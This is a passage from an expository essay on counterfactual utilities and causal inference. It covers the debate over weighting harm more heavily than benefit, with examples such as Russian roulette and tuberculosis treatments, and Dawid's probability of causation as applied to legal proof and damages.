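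The result depends on the outcomes being independent. Suppose a machine draws one random number between 0 and 1 and fires if the number is below 1/6 in the current game, or below 1/7 in the new one. The chance of death in each game is the same as before, but now nobody who would survive the current game would die in the new one. Switching saves 1/42 of players and kills none, so its expected utility is 1/84 and the player should switch. A player with this utility must therefore consider how the two guns would behave together, although only one will be used.

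Gelman and Mikhaeil could have avoided the problem by returning to a standard utility, but they call this too easy, since it abandons the principle they wanted to express. They instead use stochastic potential outcomes. Every player then has a 5/6 chance of survival in the current game and a 6/7 chance in the new one, so switching makes everybody better off, and its utility is

0.5 × (6/7 − 5/6) = 1/84.

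With fixed outcomes, the preprint applies the double weight to each player's pair and then averages. With stochastic outcomes, it averages over the spin of the cylinder before applying the double weight. The order matters because the rule treats gains and losses differently. At one point the preprint gives the survival probability in the current game as 1/6, but the calculation uses the correct value, 5/6.

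### Snakebites and Social Security numbers

The same arithmetic has a different meaning in the medical example. A snakebite is fatal without an antidote. The current antidote works for everyone except the 1/6 of people who have a certain genetic condition, and a new one works for everyone except the 1/7 who have another, unrelated condition. Doctors can't test for either condition and can give only one antidote. Here the 5/42 of patients who have only the second condition would die because of the switch. Gelman and Mikhaeil treat these outcomes as fixed, so their rule gives −1/21 and doctors keep the current antidote.

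This is how they distinguish variation across people from uncertainty within one person. But a bitten patient who knows nothing about their genes faces a 1/6 or 1/7 chance of death, depending on the antidote, just like the player. If the patient wants to survive, the new antidote is better for the same reason that the new game is.

The two cases differ in what research could achieve. A genetic test would let doctors give each patient an antidote that works, so that only the 1/42 with both conditions would die. No test of the players could do the same for Russian roulette. That difference is a good reason to pay for a test, but not to keep using the worse antidote until one exists.

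Another example from Gelman and Mikhaeil shows how hard it is to decide what counts as chance. A company is about to lose every customer whose Social Security number is divisible by 6, and it can arrange to lose those whose number is divisible by 7 instead. Each customer's fate is fixed, as in the snakebite example, but the numbers are unrelated to anything relevant about the customers. Gelman and Mikhaeil think it could make sense to treat the outcomes as random here. They conclude that the right model depends on why someone wants to weight harm more heavily, and they call this a feature of the approach. Two doctors who agree about every probability and about the weight on harm could still choose differently because they disagree about what counts as chance.

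### Three tuberculosis treatments

Russian roulette has two options and two outcomes. Sawant and Stensrud show that more options and outcomes bring a new difficulty, even when harm and benefit have equal weight. Their invented example has six outcomes for a patient with latent tuberculosis, from worst to best:

1. death within a year
2. tuberculosis that resists strong antibiotics
3. tuberculosis that resists weak antibiotics
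4. latent tuberculosis
5. cure with side effects
6. cure without side effects

Trials have found these results:

| Treatment | Outcomes |
|---|---|
| None | 1/6 die (1), 5/6 still have latent tuberculosis (4) |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 get the strongly resistant form (2), 1/2 recover with side effects (5) |
| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 get the less resistant form (3), 1/6 recover without side effects (6) |

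Doctors compare the treatments in pairs and prefer the one that does better for more patients. Strong antibiotics do worse than no treatment only for patients who would have had outcome 4 untreated and get outcome 2 instead. These are between 1/3 and 1/2 of patients, depending on how the potential outcomes are paired, so strong antibiotics do better for at least half. By the same reasoning, weak antibiotics do better than strong ones for between 1/2 and 2/3 of patients. But weak antibiotics do worse than no treatment for between 2/3 and 5/6. Doctors who switched from no treatment to strong antibiotics, and then to weak ones, would end up with a treatment that is worse for most patients than no treatment.

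Better data about the pairing would not remove the circle, because the circle is present for every possible pairing. In the extreme cases, though, the comparisons involving strong antibiotics become ties.

Sawant and Stensrud argue that the circular preferences arise because the rule ignores how much better one outcome is than another. It counts a move from death to resistant tuberculosis the same as a move from a cure with side effects to a cure without them. Giving each outcome a utility and comparing treatments by expected utility makes circular preferences impossible. With the values 1 to 6, all three treatments have an expected utility of 3.5. With the values 0, 3, 4, 5, 9 and 10, strong antibiotics are best, and with 0, 1, 5, 8, 9 and 10, no treatment is best. Dawid's approach therefore still requires the doctor to make a difficult judgement, but the judgement is about how bad each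 outcome is, and a patient can help to make it.

Weighting harm more heavily can remove the circle, but the result is still odd. If harm counts more than five times as much as benefit, no switch between the three treatments is worthwhile, so doctors keep whichever one they already use.

### Axioms for whole sets of potential outcomes

Koch and colleagues argue that these examples do not show counterfactual utilities to be incoherent. They keep von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms: completeness (a person can compare any two lotteries), transitivity (preferences do not run in circles), independence, and continuity (tiny changes in probability do not cause jumps in preference). In the original theory, a prize is an outcome, such as recovery, but in theirs it is an action together with the outcomes of every available action. "Treated and recovered, but would have died untreated" and "treated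 and recovered, but would have recovered anyway" are therefore different prizes.

They prove that preferences between lotteries over these larger prizes satisfy the four axioms exactly when the person maximises the expected value of some counterfactual utility. The proof applies the original theorem, which works for any finite set of prizes, even if nobody ever sees the whole prize.

A player who sticks with the more dangerous revolver therefore breaks none of the four axioms. The people in Allais's puzzle don't break them either, because a regret utility assigns different values to winning nothing when the other ticket paid and winning nothing when it did not.

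Koch and colleagues apply the Russian roulette numbers to a courtroom to show that the preference can even be sensible. Suppose that 5/6 of arrested people avoid rearrest before trial if the judge releases them, and 6/7 do if the judge sets cash bail. If a person's outcomes under release and bail are independent, bail prevents a rearrest for 14% of people and causes one for 12%. A judge who thinks harm done by the state is worse than harm it fails to prevent may prefer release.

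The judge's choice seems reasonable, but a standard utility can also explain it. Bail is a burden on everyone who receives it, and the judge can count that burden against imposing it. Release is then better whenever the burden exceeds 1/42 of the value of preventing a rearrest. Koch and colleagues note that a standard utility would also favor the riskier revolver if the burden of switching were large enough. The courtroom looks different from roulette mainly because switching revolvers imposes no burden.

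### The axiom that Dawid assumes

Koch and colleagues also identify an additional axiom, *irrelevance of counterfactual outcomes*, that separates standard utilities from counterfactual ones. It applies to two situations in which the decision maker takes the same action for people with the same recorded characteristics, and the resulting outcome has the same distribution. The decision maker must then be indifferent between the situations, whatever the other actions would have led to.

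In the medical example, the drug could harm nobody or as many as 21% of patients. According to the axiom, giving everyone the drug is equally good in both cases.

The axiom reduces a counterfactual utility to a standard one. If two patients both receive the drug and recover, but one would have died without it, the decision maker must be indifferent between the two cases, so u(1; 0, 1) = u(1; 1, 1). Two deaths after treatment must also count the same even if the drug caused only one of them, so u(1; 0, 0) = u(1; 1, 0). The same argument for untreated patients shows that u(x; y0, y1) depends only on x and y_x. Conversely, every utility of that kind satisfies the axiom, because its expected value depends only on the distribution of the outcome under the chosen treatment.

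Given the other four axioms, irrelevance of counterfactual outcomes is therefore Dawid's second premise, stated in terms of potential outcomes. Dawid never has to adopt it as an axiom, because his decision tree cannot represent the unchosen outcome. Mueller and Pearl's cautious man rejects it, since he cares whether the drug or the disease would kill him. The proof shows that Dawid and the cautious man disagree about what matters, and that neither has made a logical mistake.

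### Why the circle appears

When Sawant and Stensrud's doctors compare strong antibiotics with no treatment, the prize they evaluate is "strong antibiotics, when the alternative was nothing". When they compare strong with weak antibiotics, it is "strong antibiotics, when the alternative was weak ones". These are different prizes, so the three comparisons involve six prizes and not three. If the doctors score each by the chance that the chosen treatment does better than the alternative, and outcomes under different treatments are independent, they get a single ranking:

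| Treatment | Alternative | Chance of doing better |
|---|---|---|
| None | Weak | 69% |
| Strong | None | 58% |
| Weak | Strong | 58% |
| None | Strong | 42% |
| Strong | Weak | 42% |
| Weak | None | 31% |

This ranking becomes circular only if we drop the middle column and treat strong antibiotics as one thing with one value. Koch and colleagues call this projecting preferences onto realised outcomes.

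They suggest that a doctor with three treatments should evaluate all three together, using one utility over all the potential outcomes. This always produces a ranking without cycles. Suppose the doctor scores each treatment by the average number of alternatives it beats. No treatment scores 1.11, strong antibiotics 1.00 and weak antibiotics 0.89, so the doctor gives no treatment. If the manufacturer withdraws the weak antibiotics, the same method gives strong antibiotics 0.58 and no treatment 0.42. The doctor would then start prescribing strong antibiotics because a drug the doctor wasn't prescribing had left the market.

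The money pump is also less of a threat than it first appears. In *Some implications of a more general form of regret theory*, Loomes and Sugden (1987) extended their theory to choices among more than two actions and showed that a money pump need not bankrupt people whose preferences between pairs are circular. A person who sees that three options are available can compare them all at once and stop trading.

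But someone who wants to compare treatments two at a time, and never go round in a circle, has little freedom. Adapting earlier results on regret, Koch and colleagues show that a utility guarantees this for all lotteries and all pairings only if it has the form

u(x; y0, y1) = u(y_x) + h(y0, y1),

where h is the same whichever option the person chooses. The term h cannot affect a choice, so in practice the person has a standard utility. Medical evidence usually does arrive as comparisons of two treatments at a time, which makes this restriction a serious practical argument for Dawid's premise.

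### Their criticism of stochastic outcomes

Koch and colleagues also reject Gelman and Mikhaeil's remedy. Their theorem requires only a joint distribution of the potential outcomes, so it holds whether each person's outcomes are fixed or random. They argue that Gelman and Mikhaeil's answer changes entirely because of averaging before comparing, and they raise three objections to that step.

They say that the step is ambiguous. A table of utilities for life and death does not say what a 6/7 chance of life is worth when the alternative is a 5/6 chance. Writing p0 and p1 for the survival chances in the current and new games, one formula that fits the table is

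0.5(1 − p0)p1 − p0(1 − p1),

which gives −1/21 and keeps the dangerous game. Another gives 0.5 whenever p1 is larger than p0 and −1 whenever it is smaller, which leads the player to switch. This is the formula that Koch and colleagues attribute to Gelman and Mikhaeil. In fact, Gelman and Mikhaeil multiply 0.5 by the difference between the chances, which is how they get 1/84. Their formula applies to any two utilities, so they have specified how to extend it, although someone who starts with only a table would still have to choose.

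The next objection is that averaging first removes the asymmetry it was meant to preserve. If everyone has the same chances, the rule always selects the action with the higher chance of survival, just as a standard utility does. This is true, but Gelman and Mikhaeil want the asymmetry to apply between different kinds of people. Suppose, to put invented numbers on their headache example, that half of patients have migraines. The old drug helps 0% of migraine patients and 60% of the others, while a new one helps 30% and 40%. The new drug raises the overall rate from 30% to 35%, but the rule counts gains half as much as losses, so it scores the change at 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.30 − 0.5 × 0.20 = −0.025 and favors the old drug. The asymmetry still affects the choice here, so the disagreement with Dawid remains.

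Finally, Koch and colleagues say the rule breaks the independence axiom. They compare treating people the drug is certain to save with treating people it is certain to kill. The first is better, so a 40% chance of being saved and a 60% chance of being killed should be better than certain death. The formula they use gives the mixture and certain death the same score, 0. But Gelman and Mikhaeil's own formula gives the mixture −0.2 and certain death −1, which is the right order, so this counterexample does not work against it.

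### Utilities that data can identify

A coherent counterfactual utility may still be useless to a doctor if its expected value depends on the pairing of potential outcomes. Koch and Imai prove exactly when it doesn't. Assume consistency, ignorability among people with the same recorded characteristics, and some people receiving each treatment in every group. The data then identify the expected utility of every policy, in every possible population, if and only if the utility is a sum with one term for each potential outcome:

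u(x; y0, y1) = u_0(x; y0) + u_1(x; y1).

We can compare policies without knowing their absolute value if the utility has this form plus a term h(y0, y1) that does not depend on the action.

A sum is sufficient because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, and each average involves only one potential outcome. To see why nothing else will do when outcomes are 0 or 1, take two populations. In one, half the patients survive either way and half die either way. In the other, the drug saves half the patients and kills half. Survival is 50% with and without the drug in both, so no trial can tell them apart. A utility with an identified expected value must therefore give them the same average for each action x:

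u(x; 0, 0) + u(x; 1, 1) = u(x; 0, 1) + u(x; 1, 0).

If the doctor only needs to compare treating with not treating, the gain from treating must satisfy the same equation. In Russian roulette the gains are 0 and 0 on the left, and 0.5 and −1 on the right, so the equation fails. It would hold if harm and benefit had equal weight. With two actions and a yes-or-no outcome, then, the extra weight on harm makes the answer depend on the pairing. But if a treatment is known to harm nobody, the two separate distributions already fix the pairing.

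With two actions, additive utilities give a doctor nothing that a standard utility cannot. Suppose a doctor values recovery at 1 and subtracts r if the other treatment would also have worked:

u(x; y0, y1) = y_x − r y_{1−x}.

Adding r(y0 + y1) changes the utility by the same amount for both actions, so it can't change the choice. The result is (1 + r)y_x, a standard utility. Koch and Imai prove that every additive utility for two actions reduces to a standard utility in this way.

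With three or more actions the reduction can fail. Suppose a doctor can do nothing, give a tablet or operate. Half of patients recover without treatment, and surgery always works. The loss is 1 if the patient does not recover, plus 0.05 for the tablet or 0.40 for surgery. The doctor also regrets operating on someone the tablet would have cured, and adds 0.40 to the loss when this happens. The expected losses depend on how often the tablet works:

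| Action | Tablet cures 20% | Tablet cures 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Tablet | 0.80 + 0.05 = 0.85 | 0.50 + 0.05 = 0.55 |
| Surgery | 0.40 + 0.40 × 0.20 = 0.48 | 0.40 + 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.60 |

The doctor operates if the tablet cures 20% of patients and does nothing if it cures 50%. No standard loss can produce this change, because the expected losses of surgery and of doing nothing would each depend only on that option's outcomes, which are the same in both cases.

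Koch and Imai say that additive losses measure the difficulty of a decision as well as its accuracy, because they depend on how many alternatives would have succeeded. In their main example, a judge can release, supervise or detain an arrested person, and regrets a harsh measure when a milder one would have prevented crime. With their numbers, a judge without regret always detains. As the regret grows, the judge switches to supervision and eventually release.

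They point out that additive losses are consistent with Dawid's framework, because these losses depend only on the separate outcome distributions. This is right about the evidence, since a three-arm trial supplies every number in the table, but not about the decision rule. Dawid's doctor evaluates surgery by the outcomes of surgery, whereas this doctor also considers the tablet's success rate. It may be hard to explain to patients why a better tablet has led the doctor to withhold an operation that always works and give no treatment, so that half the patients no longer recover.

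### What coherence establishes

The four axioms are a good answer to the charge that caring about unchosen outcomes is irrational in itself, but they give no reason to care about those outcomes. If a prize can include any detail, the axioms rule out very little. Someone who valued recovery more on Tuesdays could satisfy them as easily as someone who weights harm twice as heavily as benefit.

They also require the person to rank prospects that nobody can offer. These include the policies of a doctor who sees both of each patient's potential outcomes, and comparisons between populations that differ only in how those outcomes are paired. Koch and colleagues need such comparisons to determine the utility, because they show that a person's choices between policies for one population cannot separate the person's utility from their beliefs about the pairing.

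For example, a doctor may refuse to give the drug to the men in Mueller and Pearl's example because she thinks it harms 21% of them and she weights harm 2.5 times as heavily as benefit. Another doctor may refuse because she thinks it harms 10% and she weights harm 4 times as heavily. Treatment has a negative net value for both doctors, and nothing they do for these men would show which belief and weight each doctor has.

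Someone who rejects Dawid's premise but has an additive utility will choose between two treatments as Dawid would with some standard utility. If their utility isn't additive, their choice can depend on how outcomes under the two treatments are paired, which a trial does not reveal. The proof of coherence does not answer Dawid's 2000 objection to untestable assumptions.

Koch and colleagues answer Dawid and Senn by saying that statisticians should not prescribe utilities, but should find the best decision for the utility a person has and say how uncertain it is. This is a fair reply to anyone who would forbid a patient to care about avoidable harm. But a statistician who follows it will often have to report that the best decision is unknown and would remain so after a trial of any size. Gelman welcomed the paper in a blog post with the same title, *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with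 Counterfactual Utility*. He wrote that he doesn't see the appeal of utilities based on counterfactuals and that regret has never made sense to him as a concept in decision theory, and the axioms don't require him to change his mind.

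## Judging what caused a past event

Dawid's second aspirin question is whether taking the tablets caused a headache to end, given that both events are known to have happened. The "but for" test that courts use makes this question precise by treating the aspirin as the cause if the headache would have stayed without it.

In his 2000 comment, Pearl wrote both of Dawid's questions as formulas. The answer to the first, "Will it help if I take aspirin?", is

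Pr(Y(1) = headache gone) − Pr(Y(0) = headache gone).

The answer to the second is

Pr(Y(0) = still has headache | took aspirin, headache gone).

A trial can supply both terms of the first formula, since each concerns one treatment. In the second formula, the person took aspirin, so learning that the headache went away means learning the value of Y(1). If the decision to take aspirin carries no information about the potential outcomes, the formula becomes

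Pr(Y(1) = gone and Y(0) = still there) / Pr(Y(1) = gone).

The numerator is the probability of a pair of potential outcomes. How the outcomes are paired doesn't matter when choosing between actions, because the loss from each action depends on only one of them. When judging what caused a past event, however, a person uses one potential outcome as evidence about the other, and the strength of that evidence depends on their joint distribution.

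Pearl challenged Dawid to express the second quantity without counterfactuals, and Dawid has not done so.

### The probability of causation

Dawid, Musio and Murtas (2017), in *The Probability of Causation*, study the same quantity for any exposure and outcome. With X = 1 for exposure and Y = 1 for the outcome, the *probability of causation* is

PC = Pr(Y(0) = 0 | X = 1, Y = 1).

Suppose a disease develops in 30% of people exposed to a chemical and 12% of people not exposed, and the two groups do not otherwise differ. Of 1,000 exposed people, 300 become ill, and about 120 would have become ill without the chemical. At most 120 of the 300 cases would therefore have occurred anyway, so the chemical caused at least 180. It may have caused all 300 if it prevented the disease in the 120 people who would have become ill without it. For an exposed person who is ill, the probability of causation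 (PC) lies between 180/300 = 0.6 and 1.

The same reasoning gives the general bounds. If RR is the *risk ratio*, the risk with exposure divided by the risk without it, then

max(0, 1 − 1/RR) ≤ PC ≤ min(1, Pr(Y = 0 | X←0) / Pr(Y = 1 | X←1)).

The upper bound is below 1 only if the two risks add up to more than 100%. For a rare disease, these data can therefore never show that the exposure was probably harmless in a particular case.

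Extra assumptions give an exact value for the probability of causation (PC). If the chemical protects nobody, PC is 0.6, which Pearl says is the figure epidemiologists usually report. If the two potential outcomes are independent, PC is 0.88. The trial data fit both assumptions equally well.

The probability of causation can be high even when the exposure is very safe. *Individual Causation with Biased Data* (Musio and Dawid, 2023) uses Nordic records on a Covid-19 vaccine and myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle. A 20-year-old man considering the vaccine faces a myocarditis risk of about 3 in 10,000. If he is vaccinated and develops myocarditis, the probability that the vaccine caused it is at least 0.97, because the disease is so uncommon in unvaccinated men his age that few of the cases after vaccination could have happened anyway.

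These bounds also require that the person making the judgement learn nothing more about the potential outcomes from the fact of exposure. Someone judging their own headache already knows how bad it was when they took the aspirin, but an onlooker, such as a judge, may learn from the decision to take it that the headache was severe. The bounds then change, but researchers can still calculate them if they have both a trial and records of what people chose. Suppose that 12% of all people in the records are unexposed and ill, and the trial shows that 12% of people would become ill without exposure. Then everyone who would become ill without exposure is already in the unexposed group. Nobody who chose exposure would have become ill without it, so PC is exactly 1.

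### Proof in court

The civil standard of proof is that a claim is more likely than not to be true. This measures something different from the 5% chance of error that scientists seem to accept. A very large study could pass the scientific test by showing that a chemical raises a risk from 10% to 12%, but the probability of causation (PC) for an exposed person who is ill could still be anywhere between 0.17 and 1. *Too Many Probabilities*, a law article by Barnes (2001), observes that judges and lawyers new to statistics want to believe that science has the tougher standard, because courts seem to accept a 49% chance of error.

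When the risk ratio is above 2, PC is above one half, so a claim that the chemical caused the illness meets the civil standard if exposure raises the risk from 12% to 30%. Dawid and his co-authors warn that a risk ratio below 2 does not imply that PC is below one half. If the risk without exposure were 18%, the risk ratio would be 1.67 and PC would lie between 0.4 and 1, so neither the claimant nor the company would have shown whether the chemical probably caused the illness. Dawid, Musio and Murtas end by sympathizing with a judge who learns that PC lies between 0.4 and 0.8.

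In *Fitting Science Into Legal Contexts*, Dawid, Faigman and Fienberg (2014) argue that questions about the causes of effects need their own framing, and possibly different data from the trials and surveys that scientists use to study the effects of causes. Courts already separate the two kinds of question to some extent. In the Lipitor lawsuit, the women suing Pfizer had to show that the drug can cause diabetes (*general causation*) and that it caused theirs (*specific causation*). The court found no proof of general causation at doses of 10, 20 or 40 mg, but left the question open for 80 mg. It found no proof of specific causation in the two cases chosen for close study, and Pfizer won.

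Benfluorex, a diabetes drug sold in France as Mediator, shows how hard it is to apply group data to one claimant. The French health agency attributed about 500 deaths to it. One study found that patients taking it were 3.1 times as likely to go to hospital with heart valve disease. If this were the true causal risk ratio, the probability of causation (PC) would be at least 0.68. A second study compared 27 patients who had the disease with 54 who did not, and found an adjusted odds ratio of 17.1. The odds ratio is close to the risk ratio when a disease is rare, so this result would put PC above 0.9.

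In *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality*, Dawid, Musio and Fienberg (2013) set three conditions for a judge to draw conclusions from this about one woman with valve disease. The patients who took the drug must be comparable with those who did not, after adjusting for recorded characteristics. The woman must resemble the patients studied. The judge must also know enough about her that her taking the drug reveals nothing further about her health. Dawid and his co-authors doubt that these conditions often hold. Estimates from limited data are also uncertain, which adds to the uncertainty of the interval.

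### Narrowing the interval

Information about the kind of person affected can help. In an example by Dawid, Musio and Murtas, 36% of people have the outcome with exposure and 18% without it, so PC lies between 0.5 and 1. The population consists of two equally common types:

| Type | Outcome if exposed | Outcome if not exposed | PC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 12% | 0.8 to 1 |
| B | 12% | 24% | 0 to 1 |

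A claimant of type A has a strong case. Even if nobody knows the claimant's type, the lower bound on the probability that exposure caused the outcome rises from 0.5 to 0.67. Of 1,000 exposed people, 360 have the outcome, and exposure must have caused at least 240 of these cases, all among type A. The bound from the overall figures was lower because exposure also prevented cases among type B, which offset some of the cases it caused.

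Evidence about how the exposure works can lower the upper bound on PC. Suppose the chemical that raises the disease risk from 12% to 30% can act only by damaging the liver. Damage occurs in 25% of exposed people and 2.5% of others, and the disease develops in 90% of people with damage and 10% of people without it. Among 1,000 exposed people, 300 become ill, and 75 of those have no liver damage. The chemical could have caused illness in these 75 only by preventing liver damage that would have kept them well, and this can be true of at most two or three of them. PC is therefore at most 0.76 instead of 1. If a doctor examines the claimant's liver, the interval for PC becomes 0.8 to 1 if there is damage and 0 to 0.03 if there is none.

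Political scientists and aid agencies often look for evidence of this kind at many points between a policy and its result. *Bounding Causes of Effects with Mediators* (Dawid, Humphreys and Musio, 2019) shows that this may achieve little. In its example, a medicine raises the share of healthy schoolchildren from one third to two thirds. Ann took the medicine and is healthy, so PC lies between 0.5 and 1. If the effect passes through a long chain of similar steps and researchers find the expected result at every one, the lower bound rises only to 0.58.

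We can learn more from whether Ann took the medicine. Suppose children can get it only by prescription and it works for every child who takes it. If Ann took it, the probability that the prescription made her healthy is exactly two thirds, because a third of children would have been healthy anyway. If she never took it, the probability is zero. In general, evidence about intermediate steps can rule out a cause but can't establish one with certainty.

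Musio and Dawid show with invented figures that leaving out a relevant variable can also give a wrong interval. In their example, vaccination can cause a blood clot only by thickening the blood, and a person's sex influences all three. The claimant was vaccinated and had a clot, but the court knows neither their sex nor whether their blood thickened.

| What the researchers allow for | PC |
|---|---|
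| Sex and blood thickening | 0 to 0.21 |
| Sex only | 0 to 0.53 |
| Blood thickening only | 0.24 to 0.59 |
| Neither | 0.29 to 0.97 |

The first two rows are both correct, and evidence on the mechanism settles an undecided case. The last two are wrong because differences between men and women are mistaken for effects of the vaccine. The bottom row still looks credible, and a court could not tell from the row alone that it is wrong.

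### The last headache and the next one

Pearl made the same objection about the second aspirin question as about Dawid's untestable assumptions. He argued that if the answer matters, it must affect some decision, and the results of that decision will test the answer. A theory of decisions that can't express the answer would then be incomplete.

His test was again to treat the same people repeatedly. Suppose that in each of two populations, 30% of headaches go away with aspirin and 12% without it. In the first, each person responds the same way every time. In the second, everyone has these chances at each headache, whatever happened before. The table describes people who took aspirin for their last headache and recovered.

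| Population | Next headache goes with aspirin | Next headache goes without | Probability that aspirin cured the last one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same response every time | 100% | 40% | 0.6 |
| Chance each time | 30% | 12% | 0.6 to 1 |

Someone deciding whether to take aspirin for the next headache needs the two middle columns. They contain the hypothetical probabilities P_1 and P_0 for a person with a known history. Dawid's decision tree can use these probabilities, and repeated trials can estimate them to any desired precision.

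The last column gives a judgment about a past event. Repeated trials settle that judgment in the first population, because a person who goes without aspirin next time finds out what would have happened last time. In the second population, they leave it as uncertain as before. Pearl's test therefore works for PC only when the past and future occasions are alike in everything that matters to the outcome.

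Pearl also claimed that most practical decisions raise questions of the second kind, because people usually act on observations that their action could change, such as a patient's symptoms. But a doctor sees the current symptoms before treatment, and the treatment can change only later ones, so a decision tree can treat them as separate variables. Pearl acknowledged this, adding that it would require detailed data over time for every possible set of observations. Such data may be hard to get, but the question is still about the next outcome.

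### Damages

A court's decision to award damages does depend on a verdict about the past. Suppose the loss is 1 if the court makes a company pay for an illness it did not cause or refuses compensation for one it did, and 0 if the court decides correctly. If PC is the probability that the company caused the illness, the expected loss is 1 − PC for ordering payment and PC for refusing, so the court should order payment when PC is above one half. Pearl is right that P_1 and P_0 are not enough here. They might show only that PC lies between 0.4 and 0.8, for example, and then the court can't tell which decision has the smaller expected loss. But his test by results fails, because judges never learn whether an award was correct.

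The counterfactual enters this decision through the loss, which lawmakers choose. Courts also choose which counterfactual to consider. When American states sued tobacco companies for hiding the dangers of smoking, the companies could have argued that better-informed smokers would have lived longer and cost the health services more. Dawid, Musio and Fienberg report that courts usually rejected this defence. The courts instead compared the actual costs with those of an imagined population that lived just as long as the real one but in better health. Dawid and Musio call the choice of what to hold fixed "a matter of imagination rather than science".

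Lawmakers could also choose a rule that avoids the counterfactual. They could make the company pay every exposed person who becomes ill a fraction 1 − 1/RR of the full damages. For 1,000 exposed people, of whom 300 become ill, the two rules compare as follows, if claimants have the burden of proof:

| Risk without exposure | Extra illnesses among the exposed | Full awards under the civil standard | Equivalent full awards under the proportional rule |
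|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 180 | 300 | 180 |
| 18% | 120 | 0 | 120 |

Under the proportional rule, the company pays for the increase in illness, which depends only on P_1 and P_0. If the law's purpose is to make companies take account of the harm their products cause, this is the better rule, and applying it doesn't require knowing which claimants the chemical made ill.

The proportional rule is less suitable if the purpose is to compensate only the people a company has wronged. With a background risk of 12%, each ill person would get 60% of the damages, including up to 120 people who would have been ill anyway. Compensating only those wronged is the purpose of current law, at least in form. *Causality and Association* (2007), an article comparing the statistical and legal approaches, notes that a court treats a fact as certain once someone has proved it on the balance of probabilities. Lawmakers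 who want to keep that purpose must accept that courts will have to decide whether each person would have been ill anyway, which data often can't show.

In his conversation with Vovk and Shafer, Dawid agreed that the causes of effects are mostly a matter of assigning responsibility, and said that nobody has a good way of dealing with the subject. He thought Pearl's structural models work well for the effects of causes but leave too many ambiguities when researchers use them to explain a past event. In 2000 he had tried a version that allowed for chance, but it still needed a counterfactual construction, and he said it annoyed him that he hadn't been able to escape counterfactuals.
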